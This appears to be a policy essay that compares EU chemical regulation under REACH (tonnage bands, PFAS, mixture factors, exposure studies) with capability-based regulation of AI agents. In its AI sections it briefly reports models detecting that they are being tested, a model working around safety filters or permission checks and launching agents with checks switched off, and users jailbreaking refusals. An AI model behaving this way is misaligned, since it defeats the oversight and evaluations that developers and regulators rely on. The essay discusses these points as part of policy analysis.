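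Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS) are the best-known case. Manufacturers use these synthetic chemicals in products such as non-stick coatings and firefighting foam, and many of the chemicals hardly break down in nature because their carbon–fluorine bonds are so strong. In 2019 the EU identified GenX, a PFAS that also moves easily through water, as a substance of very high concern. The EU used the case-by-case criterion because GenX did not meet the standard tests for building up in living things.

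US law used to let companies make small amounts of new PFAS after only a brief review. A company that makes no more than 10,000 kg of a new chemical each year can apply for a low-volume exemption from the full review. EPA proposed raising the limit to this level from 1,000 kg in 1993. JD Supra's *EPA Removes Toxic Substances Control Act Exemptions for PFAS* explains that a company could start production if EPA did not respond within 30 days.

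In December 2024 EPA excluded all PFAS from this exemption and from a similar one for chemicals with low releases and exposures. EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) also excluded certain PBT chemicals and required EPA's approval before production under either exemption could begin. The rule sent new PFAS to full review at any volume but did not ban them.

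The American Chemistry Council, which represents US chemical companies, objected that this put an unnecessary hurdle in the way of PFAS. In its statement, published in Indian Chemical News as *ACC statement on TSCA new chemicals review final procedural rule* (2024), it also complained that EPA was failing to finish full reviews within the 90 days the law allows. Slow reviews are a real problem, particularly if a new chemical would replace a worse one. That is a reason to speed up the reviews, but it does not change how PFAS accumulate.

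Persistence is hard to classify as either hazard or exposure. It is a property of the substance, so Article 57 treats it as a hazard, but it does harm by prolonging and increasing exposure. This is why a very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB) substance can be of very high concern before anyone has shown it is toxic. If evidence of harm turned up decades later, nobody could remove the substance from rivers and soil at a reasonable cost.

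Even here, tonnage matters indirectly. Regulators can identify a vPvB substance at any volume, but REACH normally requires a study of build-up in fish only from 100 tonnes a year. Below that, regulators have to rely on computer models, data from similar substances or evidence of the chemical in wildlife.

### The dispute over the generic risk approach

EU regulators have two ways to decide whether to restrict a hazardous substance. In a specific risk assessment, they estimate exposure for each use and compare it with a safe level, as in the risk characterisation ratio. Under the generic risk approach, they assume that certain kinds of use lead to unacceptable exposure and restrict those uses without estimating exposure. REACH already does this for substances classified as causing cancer, mutations or reproductive harm. Factories can still use these substances, but companies cannot sell them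 to the general public above set concentrations, alone or in mixtures, even if a calculation would show a tiny dose.

A rule about consumer products takes exposure into account once, for a whole class of uses. Critics often describe this approach as regulation by hazard alone, which is not quite right.

*Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation* (2025), by the Swedish non-profit ChemSec, argues for extending the approach to all the most harmful chemicals. ChemSec says that authorities do not know all the places where companies use hazardous chemicals, so they cannot estimate exposure across a product's life, from factory to waste. Specific assessments usually take one chemical at a time, although people are exposed to many at once. ChemSec also argues that some chemicals have no safe level of exposure.

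Its main example is bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in some plastics. In 2006 the European Food Safety Authority set a tolerable intake of 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per day, and it found no reason to change this in four later reviews. It lowered the figure to 4 micrograms in 2015 and to 0.2 nanograms in 2023, a total reduction by a factor of 250,000. For someone who took in 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per day throughout, the ratio of exposure to tolerable intake would have risen from 0.002 in 2006, well within the limit, to 500 in 2023, only because the limit changed.

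Industry has complained for decades that regulators focus too much on hazard. In EPA's *1989 TSCA Industry Seminar Questions and Answers*, a questioner argued that risk depends on both hazard and exposure, and asked why scarce resources should go to expensive tests or controls when a low value for either keeps the risk minimal. In the industry's view, a generic ban can remove useful products that harm nobody, and companies would protect more people by spending the money on uses with high exposure. EPA partly agreed with the questioner, saying that low exposure could ease its concern about a high hazard, but pointed out that the law also let it act on exposure.

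Generic bans can also push companies towards substitutes that are no better. Bisphenol S became a common replacement for BPA in till receipts, and it is now also on the Candidate List, for reproductive toxicity and hormone disruption. Defenders of the generic approach can answer that regulators should restrict such chemicals as a group, and ECHA does consider whether one listed substance could replace another. But grouping works only if regulators can tell in advance which related chemicals share the hazard.

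ChemSec overstates its case when it says that the EU has never acted too early or too forcefully. Once a chemical is off the market, nobody can observe the harm it would have done, so an unnecessary ban is hard to recognise. The safe level set for BPA turned out to be badly wrong, but it took hundreds of new studies to find that out, and hazard classifications also depend on studies.

ChemSec's argument is strongest for persistent substances in consumer products, where exposure is hard to estimate and mistakes are hard to undo. ChemSec accepts that specific assessment might be useful in a sealed environment with known exposure routes, such as a closed industrial process. Cases in between are harder, such as a hormone-disrupting chemical in paint used by professionals, where some exposure data exist but scientists disagree about whether the chemical has a safe threshold. The EU's Chemicals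 Strategy for Sustainability proposed extending the generic approach to all the most harmful substances, but the suspension of the REACH reform in April 2026 has made that unlikely for now.

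## How well tonnage measures exposure

REACH's tonnage bands are based on the assumption that people are exposed to more of a substance when companies make more of it. Botham, Cronin and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of health concerns not addressed by REACH for low tonnage chemicals*, write that annual tonnage may be considered a surrogate for human exposure. Researchers at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) have tested this by comparing production figures with the chemicals found in Americans' urine and blood. They found that production volume was a weak guide to exposure, and that whether people encounter a chemical at home mattered much more.

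### Production volume and what people take in

The research was part of ExpoCast, an EPA project to forecast exposure to thousands of chemicals that nobody has measured in people. To check their forecasts, the researchers used the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which covers about 10,000 people every two years and includes blood and urine tests. They estimated daily intake from the urine tests by assuming that people excrete a chemical about as fast as they take it in. But the body often breaks chemicals down, and several chemicals can leave the same breakdown product, so the researchers ran the calculation many times to cover the range of intakes that would fit the data.

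The first study was Wambaugh, Setzer and colleagues (2013), *High-Throughput Models for Exposure-Based Chemical Prioritization in the ExpoCast Project*. The researchers inferred intakes for 82 chemicals and tried to explain why people took in more of some than of others. Two existing models, RAIDAR and USEtox, estimated how much of each unit released outdoors would reach people through air, water and food, and the researchers multiplied those estimates by production volume. They also tried a yes-or-no question: do people use the chemical in consumer products or indoors? Wambaugh (2013), in *High Throughput Heuristics Can Forecast Human Exposure to Environmental Chemicals*, a talk on the project, gave these results:

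| Predictor of intake | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Consumer or indoor use | 10% |
| Consumer or indoor use, plus production volume | 12% |
| Production volume × RAIDAR estimate | 4% |
| Production volume × USEtox estimate | 6% |

A perfect predictor would score 100%. Adding production volume to the yes-or-no question raised the score by two percentage points, but leaving it out did slightly better on a standard measure that penalises extra predictors. The last two results were not statistically significant. Most of the chemicals detected in the typical person were not high-volume ones.

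Consumer use was the best single predictor, but it still left 90% of the variation unexplained. For a second study, which Wambaugh (2014), in *Updates on EPA's High-Throughput Exposure Forecast (ExpoCast) Research project*, describes, the team inferred intakes for 106 chemicals and tried a longer list of predictors. It included twelve categories of use, properties such as how easily a chemical evaporates, and two columns of random numbers as a check. The best set of five consisted of production volume and four descriptions of use:

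- in both consumer products and industrial processes
- in industrial processes but not consumer products
- as the active ingredient of a pesticide
- as another ingredient of a pesticide.

Together the five explained about half of the variation, and they worked for every age group, both sexes and people of different weights.

Volume was one of the five predictors the researchers chose, which gives some support to REACH's approach. But the 50% figure is for all five together, and the other four describe use. The figure is probably also slightly too high, because the researchers chose the predictors using the same chemicals they tested them on. Individual forecasts could be very inaccurate. For triclosan, an antibacterial chemical then common in soap and toothpaste, the central forecast was about 2,000 times lower than the intakes in a 2008 EPA assessment. The model had grouped triclosan with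 other active ingredients of pesticides, most of which people take in only in very small amounts.

Ring, Arnot and colleagues (2019), in *Consensus Modeling of Median Chemical Intake for the U.S. Population*, raised the share explained to about 80%, using 114 chemicals. They sorted the chemicals by exposure route, then applied only the predictors relevant to each route. Exposure through consumer products was associated with intakes 145 times the model's starting average, and exposure through food with intakes 21 times that average. With the other predictors accounted for, higher production volume was associated with significantly higher intake only for pesticides, which the EU regulates mainly under other laws. For industrial chemicals that reach people from outside the home, Wambaugh (2019), in *The Systematic Empirical Evaluation of Models (SEEM) framework*, estimated that the effect of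 volume was close to zero, with a wide margin of error.

These studies may understate how much volume matters. When Ring and colleagues tested volume alone, it correlated with intake of consumer chemicals, so the other predictors may be masking some of its effect. The production data were also crude. The researchers had only wide ranges, such as 1 to 10 million pounds a year, and many figures were confidential, so they filled in an average. They assumed 12,500 pounds for any chemical not on the list. Errors like these weaken a correlation even if the true relationship is strong. The studies also looked at the typical member of the public, so they provide little information about factory workers or river life, which REACH is also meant to protect.

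Tonnage is a reasonable measure of how exposure to a single chemical changes as its production grows. If a company doubles its output of a solvent and sells it for the same uses, total exposure probably roughly doubles. But REACH applies the same tonnage thresholds to every substance, and tonnage is a much weaker guide to how exposure differs between chemicals. The intakes that the EPA researchers inferred from urine differed by a factor of about a million from one chemical to another, and most of that difference has to come from something other than tonnage.

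Some researchers want regulators to rely more on volume. *Addressing systemic problems with exposure assessments to protect the public’s health* argues that once US companies make or import 500 tons of a chemical a year, some people are almost certainly exposed to it, and that regulators should therefore scrutinize high-volume chemicals without waiting for urine tests to confirm exposure. This is compatible with the ExpoCast results, because high volume can be good evidence that some exposure occurs even if low volume is poor evidence that exposure is low. A tonnage threshold is therefore most likely to miss chemicals that companies make in small amounts and people use at home.

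### Tonnage counted company by company

REACH counts each registrant's tonnage separately. Suppose twelve companies each import 90 tonnes a year of the same paint additive. Together they import 1,080 tonnes, but each company is in the 10 to 100 tonne band, so none of them has to propose a 90-day study or a prenatal development study. A single company importing all 1,080 tonnes would have to propose both, along with the Annex X studies. Painters and their customers would be exposed to the same amount either way. Similarly, fifty companies importing 0.9 tonnes each would bring in 45 tonnes without any of them having to register the substance.

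The companies share their animal studies, but sharing doesn't help if none of them is required to provide one. Each legal entity also registers separately, although whether the twelve importers are competitors or subsidiaries of one group makes little difference to the people exposed.

Counting this way has practical advantages. A company knows its own tonnage but usually not its competitors', which is a commercial secret. If the bands depended on the market total, a small importer could owe a reproduction study because a rival had opened a factory. The regulator could solve the secrecy problem, since it receives every company's figures. ECHA (2012) settled on a method for calculating the total tonnage band it would publish for each registered substance. In the United States, EPA's criteria for exposure findings already use all companies' combined production. The importer's problem is about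 who pays for the study, and companies could divide the cost in proportion to their tonnage.

### Closed processes and household products

Suppose a factory makes 1,000 tonnes a year of a substance, turns it all into something else inside sealed equipment, and loses 0.001% through leaks. Another company makes 5 tonnes a year of a fragrance for air fresheners, and all of it evaporates in people's living rooms, where they breathe it in. The factory releases 10 kg and the air fresheners release 5,000 kg. Per tonne made, 100,000 times as much of the fragrance gets into the air.

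REACH partly addresses this problem by requiring much less information on substances that factories use up under strictly controlled conditions. This reduces the requirements for the sealed factory, but no rule moves the fragrance company out of the lowest band.

An alternative would be to weight each tonne by its use. Oltmanns, Licht and colleagues did something like this when they screened 15,021 substances registered under REACH for possible new risks in food. They excluded substances that factories handle under strictly controlled conditions, those that lacked crucial data, and those their models could not process, which left 2,336. They then used each substance's tonnage and uses to score how much of it would escape into the environment.

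The difficulty is finding out where the tonnes go. In *Attributing population-scale human exposure to various source categories*, Shin, McKone and Bennett write that the split of production among uses and releases is a major input but is unavailable, so they used measurements in people to estimate it. A manufacturer often sells to a distributor, which sells to a paint maker, and the manufacturer may never learn how much of its chemical ends up in nurseries.

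### Mass and nanomaterials

Nanomaterials contain particles roughly 1 to 100 nanometres across, a nanometre being a millionth of a millimetre. Manufacturers use them in sunscreens, coatings and tyres, among other products. Chemical reactions between a solid particle and the body happen at the particle's surface, and small particles have far more surface for their weight. For a sphere,

surface area per gram = 6 ÷ (density × diameter).

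A gram of titanium dioxide, a white pigment with a density of about 4.2 grams per cubic centimetre, has a surface area of about 0.7 square metres when its particles are 2,000 nanometres wide. When they are 20 nanometres wide, the surface area is about 70 square metres and there are a million times as many particles, although the tonnage is the same.

For dusts that hardly dissolve, surface area often predicts lung inflammation in rats better than mass does. By surface area, 1 tonne of the finer powder is equivalent to 100 tonnes of the coarser one, a difference of two tonnage bands. But some particles do harm mainly by dissolving and releasing toxic metal, and long, thin fibres can do harm because of their shape, so no single unit could simply replace the tonne.

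Since January 2020, REACH has required companies to describe the nanoforms of their substances and provide safety data that cover them. This improves the information registered companies must supply, but mass still determines whether a company has to register and which annexes apply.

### Several chemicals at once

Under REACH, a company shows that its substance is safe on the assumption that people are exposed to nothing else. In *Including a Mixture Allocation Factor in the REACH Revision is Crucial*, a 2025 policy paper in *Science*, Backhaus, Scholze and colleagues argue that this systematically underestimates risk. People carry many chemicals in their bodies at once, from unrelated sources, and no company or regulator is responsible for the total.

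The usual way to estimate the combined effect is to add up the chemicals' risk characterisation ratios, which are each chemical's exposure divided by its safe level. Toxicologists developed this method for chemicals that act on the body in the same way, but Backhaus and colleagues say that 30 years of experiments support it for mixtures in general. The exception is chemicals that strengthen or weaken each other's effects, but these interactions were large enough to matter in only about 5% of mixture experiments.

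EPA developed the image of a "risk cup" for this when it assessed pesticides. The cup is full when the ratios for all the chemicals a person is exposed to add up to 1. REACH currently lets each substance fill a whole cup on its own. A mixture allocation factor (MAF) would limit each substance to a fraction of the cup. In an example from Backhaus and colleagues, there are five chemicals and the factor is 5, so none may have a ratio above 1/5 and the total cannot exceed 1.

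In most real mixtures, a few chemicals take up much of the allowable combined risk and many take up very little, so a smaller factor can be enough. The table uses invented ratios for five chemicals.

| Chemical | Ratio today | With a factor of 5 (limit 0.2) | With a factor of 2.5 (limit 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
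| E | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Each chemical passes on its own today, but their combined risk exceeds the limit. With a factor of 5, the makers of both A and B would have to reduce exposure; with 2.5, only the maker of A would. The cleaning solvent in the earlier example would also have failed with a factor of 5 at 60 tonnes a year, when its ratio was about 0.6.

Choosing the factor is the hard part. A factor of 5 guarantees a safe total only if no more than five chemicals reach their limit. Twenty chemicals at their limit of 0.2 each would add up to 4, four times the safe total. Collaborative for Health and Environment's *Addressing Chemical Mixtures* reports case studies of real mixtures that suggest values from 4 to 500. One of its speakers, Rudén, recommends using 5 for high-volume chemicals until there are better data. Backhaus and colleagues also propose starting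 at 5 and revising it later. They prefer a flat factor to a separate assessment of each mixture because nobody knows what is in most mixtures. Unidentified chemicals may cause more than 90% of the toxic effects observed in samples of water, blood and tissue.

Opponents reply that chemicals below their individual limits are harmless together unless they act in the same way, and that existing safety factors leave plenty of room for combined effects. The strongest evidence against the first point is a rat experiment cited by Backhaus and colleagues, in which a mixture of 15 phthalates (chemicals that soften plastics) and pesticides caused malformed genitals in the offspring. The chemicals acted in different ways, and each dose was well below the level at which that chemical alone had shown no harm.

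The second point is harder to settle. The rat experiment doesn't show that people at the legal limits are in danger, because those limits are well below the doses that leave rats unharmed (200 times lower in the earlier example). Backhaus and colleagues answer that the safety factors barely cover the uncertainties about single chemicals. They also cite a study of declining sperm quality in which combined exposures were 5 to 100 times the acceptable total, though that study included the painkiller paracetamol, which a limit on industrial chemicals would not affect. Still, a rule that lets ten chemicals with the same effect each use up the entire safety margin is hard to defend.

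Counting tonnes more accurately would not solve the problem of mixtures. The safe amount of one substance depends on how much of the others people take in, and a company's own tonnage does not measure that.

### Missing data at low tonnage, and at high tonnage too

If tonnage is a poor guide to exposure, the gaps in REACH's testing requirements at low tonnage matter a great deal. Below 10 tonnes a year, these gaps include the effects of repeated doses and harm to fertility or unborn young.

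Botham and colleagues describe the knowledge that REACH requires about many health concerns as "relatively meagre" until the tonnage is high. The requirements seem to be based on the assumption that people encounter low-tonnage chemicals only briefly. That is reasonable for an additive that a few factories handle twice a year, but not for a bathroom spray that someone uses every morning. That person's exposure lasts just as long whether the maker sells 9 tonnes or 900.

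Large tonnage does not guarantee good data either. *REACH Compliance*, from Germany's environment ministry (BMUV), describes how German authorities screened 1,932 dossiers on older substances at 1,000 tonnes a year or more. They checked for information on repeated-dose effects, harm to reproduction and development, genetic damage, breakdown in the environment, build-up in living things, harm to wildlife, and exposure. More than half of the substances lacked the information REACH requires on at least one of these.

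A data gap does not mean a substance is dangerous. In some dossiers the company has given a reason for skipping a study, and the dispute is over whether that reason is good enough. But the law demands the most data for these substances, and companies had been selling them for decades. The law requires ECHA to examine the content of at least 20% of the dossiers in each tonnage band, which takes expert judgment. ECHA tends to pick dossiers that look deficient, so the failure rate in its checks overstates how common the gaps are. A broad screening like the German one is a better guide.

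### How the planned revision ended

In its 2020 Chemicals Strategy for Sustainability, the European Commission promised to revise REACH, but it then postponed the proposal several times. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's assessments of its own planned laws, gave a first version a negative opinion on 26 September 2025. On 27 April 2026, Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose the revision.

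The revision would have addressed some of tonnage's faults and left others alone:

| Fault | What the revision planned | Position after April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtures | A mixture allocation factor | No proposal |
| Little data at low tonnage | More required tests in the lower bands | Still possible through the annexes |
| Polymers exempt at any tonnage | A duty to register them | Dropped |
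| Tonnage counted per company | Not a main aim | Unchanged |
| Mass as the measure for nanomaterials | Not a main aim | Unchanged |

The lower bands could still change. According to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), the Commission can amend the annexes, which list the required tests, through committees of member-state experts, without a vote in Parliament. The method for calculating risk characterisation ratios is also in an annex, so in principle the Commission could introduce a mixture factor the same way, though it does not seem likely to do so soon. The European Commission's August news article *Researchers call for greater consideration of chemical mixtures* (2026) reported sympathetically on the proposal in *Science* but said that no major changes to REACH were expected in the near future.

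Ranger (2026) reports in *EU REACH regulation* that Roswall justified the decision by saying companies needed "certainty and predictability". She promised simpler procedures and better enforcement against illegal products instead. The German chemical industry association, VCI, welcomed the decision, arguing that REACH is already among the strictest chemical laws in the world and that companies need less bureaucracy. European producers had been complaining for some time about foreign competition. For them, a mixture factor of 5 would mean a limit five times stricter for every substance, even those people never encounter together in harmful amounts.

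Critics objected to both the decision and how it was made. According to Food Packaging Forum, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 93 meetings between Commission members and industry, against 14 with civil society. The count shows unequal access, but not that the meetings changed the outcome. On the decision itself, environmental groups point to a large EU programme that measured chemicals in people's bodies. The European Environmental Bureau's *Largest ever public screening finds “alarmingly high” chemical exposure* quotes the programme's researchers as finding an "urgent need" to change EU law to account for mixtures.

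Industry is right that frequent changes to the law are costly, particularly for a company planning studies that take years. That is a reason to introduce changes slowly and announce them early. It is a weaker reason to leave out a mixture factor altogether, because makers of chemicals that contribute little to the total would not have to do anything.

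## Tested capability as the counterpart of hazard

Duties on AI agents could scale as REACH's duties do only if some property of an agent corresponded to hazard. The obvious candidate is capability, meaning what the agent can do when tested. Several writers have compared AI with hazardous substances since 2020, but most treat something other than capability as the counterpart of hazard.

### Who has made the comparison

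Dodds (2020), in *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, suggests that companies register certain AI systems, such as facial recognition and self-driving cars, much as they register chemicals with ECHA. They would test the systems by agreed protocols, document the results and share data and costs. After a while, other companies might be allowed to reuse the trained models. Dodds calls this a thought experiment and lists problems with it, such as that sharing data can conflict with privacy and that companies' data needs may differ too much for sharing to help. Dodds borrows registration and data sharing from REACH but not the tonnage bands, so a system with a thousand users would face the same duties as one with a hundred million.

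Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, took over the risk equation and added a term:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate their risk equation with a chemical plant. The owner can use less dangerous chemicals (hazard), build the plant far from towns (exposure) or give workers protective clothing (vulnerability). REACH has no separate term for vulnerability, but its safety factor of 10 for differences among people partly accounts for it. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that the "×" in their equation marks only interaction, not literal multiplication. Their hazards include dishonesty and a tendency to seek power, which concern a system's behaviour more than its capability. An extended version of the equation divides by people's ability to cope with an accident. If people lost control of a very powerful system, that ability might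 be zero and the risk would have no limit.

Lawyers have adapted the factors too. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) takes the UN climate panel's model of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response and applies it to software that predicts whether an offender will reoffend. The hazards are opaque workings and poor training data, and poverty or ethnicity can make a defendant more vulnerable. Exposure is what the software might damage, such as equality before the law and the right to a defence. This is a sensible way to think about one court's software, but it gives a regulator no quantity for dividing systems into bands with increasing obligations.

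The 2026 essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares AI with PFAS. Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont noticed that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers, and the company suppressed the evidence while the chemicals spread into clothing, packaging and water. The essay raises the concern that AI harms could build up in a similar way, such as when hiring software ranks certain applicants a little lower every time they apply.

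The author also lists differences between chemicals and AI models. The set of chemicals is reasonably finite, while the number of AI models keeps growing. Small changes can make a model much more or less safe. Limits on a system that produces text can also restrict free expression, a problem that limits on solvents don't raise. The first difference seems weak, since companies in the EU once sold about 100,000 older substances. The second is more serious because chemical law relies on hazard belonging to the substance itself, staying the same over time, and showing up in standard tests that any competent laboratory can run. Capability falls short on all three, though to different degrees.

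### Capability depends on tools and computing power

Formaldehyde irritates the eyes no matter who sells it, but what an AI model can do depends much more on what people connect it to. The same model that can only explain in a chat window how to delete a company's customer database can delete it when given a command line and an administrator's password. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in February 2026 that models were essentially chat interfaces when it drew up its first safety policy in 2023. It said they had since become able to browse the web, run code and act over many steps on their own, and that each new ability had brought new risks. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when officials designate it as posing systemic risk under the EU's AI Act.

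Computing power matters as well. Developers use a huge amount of it once, to train a model, and then more each time the model does a task. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that a model often performs better if it gets more computing power at run time, for instance to reason for longer before it answers. He offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

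effective scale = training + 0.7 × extra run-time computing.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 arithmetic operations and someone runs it with 10,000 times the usual run-time computing. By Ord's rule, that adds 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude, so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 operations. The AI Act's training threshold is 10^25 operations. This model could make up the tenfold shortfall with about 27 times the usual run-time computing, since 10^(1/0.7) is about 27.

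The rule is rough, because extra computing helps most with long tasks and with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as programming, and many techniques stop helping after a certain point. But Ord also notes that OpenAI had shown a model making use of 10,000 times as much computing as its smallest reasoning model. In his view, training thresholds are meant to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", and a threshold that counted run-time computing would have to account for use. It would also have to account for how much customers can spend, because those who can pay for more computing get a more capable system from the same model.

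Toxicity is not perfectly intrinsic either, since it can depend on particle size, and REACH requires safety data that cover each nanoform. A law on agents could similarly attach each test result to a configuration, meaning the model together with its tools, permissions and run-time budget. A developer would test the most powerful configuration it sells. A bank that later gave the agent access to its payment system would need a new test, because the old result would provide little evidence about an agent that can move money.

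This means testing each agent, and there are many more agents than models. To keep the work manageable, the developer could test the model once with a broad set of tools, and businesses that used only those tools could rely on the result.

### Models change within weeks

The tolerable intake for bisphenol A fell by a factor of 250,000 between 2006 and 2023 as scientists learned more about it, while the molecule itself stayed the same. Because it hadn't changed, every earlier study still counted as evidence, which is also why companies registering the same substance can reuse old studies.

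AI developers keep replacing the models being tested. Anthropic published its results for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and it released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. A 90-day rat study begun on 1 September would still have been running on 9 November. Customers can also modify models by training them further on their own data.

Old test results keep some value. REACH lets companies fill gaps with data on similar substances, and Anthropic reasons in much the same way about similar models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on tests of Opus 5.5, says the model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 in chemical and biological ability and shared several of its weaknesses. Anthropic therefore gave both models the same classification.

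The argument works while progress is gradual. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". Chemists face a milder version of this problem when a small change to a molecule makes it much more toxic.

A change in the system, such as a new model, further training, or access to a new class of tools, would be a better trigger for new tests than a fixed timetable. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed tests of lower quality (Anthropic 2026). Six months now covers several releases, so a fixed timetable would not help much.

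### Tests without agreed guidelines

The 90-day toxicity study follows an OECD guideline, so two laboratories that test the same solvent run nearly the same study. The result is a dose in mg/kg/day, which an assessor can divide by safety factors and compare with a person's exposure. Capability evaluations, the tests that developers and outside groups run on AI models, have no shared protocol or unit.

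METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated Opus 5.5 to find out whether it was dramatically speeding up AI research at Anthropic (METR 2026). METR had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. It drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off on the final text. METR states that it did not set out to check whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic did not pay METR for the work, whereas a chemical company pays for its own tests but has to send the results to ECHA, which can demand more.

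Most evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but they become less informative once models score near the top. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a test of how well a model can plan and run a covert influence campaign. A version of the model without its safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic nevertheless called the result inconclusive, because models now score near the top of the test and the targets were simulated people.

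A benchmark also has no control group. To learn whether a model makes people more dangerous, researchers have to compare people who use it with people who don't. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices in a real laboratory to work with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

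This is better evidence than a benchmark score, because handling cells and liquids takes skills that a written test does not measure. But a trial of this size can miss a real effect, just as a small screening study in rats can. Suppose half of the 153 people worked without AI and 20% of them succeeded. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the success rate with AI were at least about 40%. The result also applies only to models that were already more than six months old at publication. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic was saying its newest model could beat experts at some biology tasks and give a would-be weapon maker "significant uplift", a claim the trial neither confirms nor refutes.

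Developers therefore use quicker exercises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from one in which experts used Mythos 5.2 on two scenarios, the first about viruses that infect bacteria and the second about rare earths. In the first, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the second. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. The estimates of time saved are weaker evidence than a randomised trial because they rely on people's guesses about how they would have managed without the model.

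Any of these tests can also understate what a model can do. Testers have to draw the ability out, for example by letting the model reason step by step or by taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out such basic techniques. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, a problem that doesn't arise when chemicals are tested on animals. Anthropic lists this as another limitation in its risk report. A developer who expects stricter duties after a high score has little reason to try hard to get one, so a law would need to specify how much effort testers must make.

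Toxicologists allow for uncertainty in tests by dividing the result by safety factors. An early version of Anthropic's policy included a similar sixfold buffer to allow for growth in scale, but the company reported in 2024 that it could not confidently predict the size of a model's buffer with its techniques. Without a unit for capability, a regulator cannot divide a test result by a safety factor. It could still sort agents into broad classes, as ECHA does with chemicals when it has evidence of harm but cannot derive a safe dose.

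### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A toxic chemical harms anyone who takes in enough of it, whereas an agent that can delete a database usually doesn't delete it. Whether it does depends on its propensity, meaning what it tends to do when it has the ability and the opportunity, and on safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests or a rule that a person must approve each deletion.

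Suppose two agents are equally able to delete a customer database. One does so by mistake in 1 of every 10,000 runs and the other in 1 of every 100. They would get the same score on a capability test, but with the same amount of use the second would destroy 100 times as many databases. To distinguish these agents, a measure of hazard has to include propensity as well as capability.

Developers measure propensity. Anthropic runs an automated test of how often a model deceives people or cooperates with misuse, and it monitors how its staff use its models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or launched further agents with those checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Propensity does not necessarily improve as capability grows. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in its products,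 the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

In deliberate misuse, the user supplies the intention, so the model's own inclinations matter less. A model may refuse to help with a weapon, but users have found ways to trick models into answering, and someone who obtains a copy of the model can train the refusals away. Testers should therefore measure what the model can do when it cooperates fully. Anthropic keeps "helpful-only" versions without safeguards, which make such a test possible. For accidents, testers should use the agent as customers will receive it, with ordinary instructions, to find out what it does without being told to.

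Safeguards outside the model should not reduce its assessed hazard. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different filters. If filters lowered the hazard, Fable would be rated less hazardous than Mythos, even though a thief who copied the model from either product would get the same thing. The chemical counterpart of a filter is an extractor fan or a sealed vessel. Under REACH, a company accounts for such equipment when it estimates exposure, because the equipment does not make a solvent less toxic. Filters should also count in the exposure estimate, provided that the developer can show they work.

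Propensity is harder to test than capability, because the dangerous behaviour may appear only once in many thousands of runs, or only in situations that testers did not think of. It therefore makes sense to test capability first. If an agent cannot carry out some kind of sabotage, nobody needs to know whether it is inclined to. REACH saves work in the same way by requiring exposure estimates only for substances with a listed hazard. In both cases, a weak first test may end the inquiry too soon.

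### How developers set thresholds

The largest developers already tie precautions to what their models can do, under policies they wrote themselves. Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, for example, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2 in the company's test reports.

| | CB-1: known weapons | CB-2: novel weapons |
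|---|---|---|
| Who would use the model | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | A team with, say, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| What the model could do | Significantly help them make or obtain a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage, and use it | Replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists in developing a weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 |
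| Anthropic's planned precautions | Filters, access controls, attempts to break the filters, security against theft | Protections at least as strong over more kinds of use, plus advice to policymakers on early detection |
| Anthropic's verdicts in autumn 2026 | Met by Mythos 5.1; treated as met by Opus 5.5 | Not met by Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 or Mythos 5.2 |

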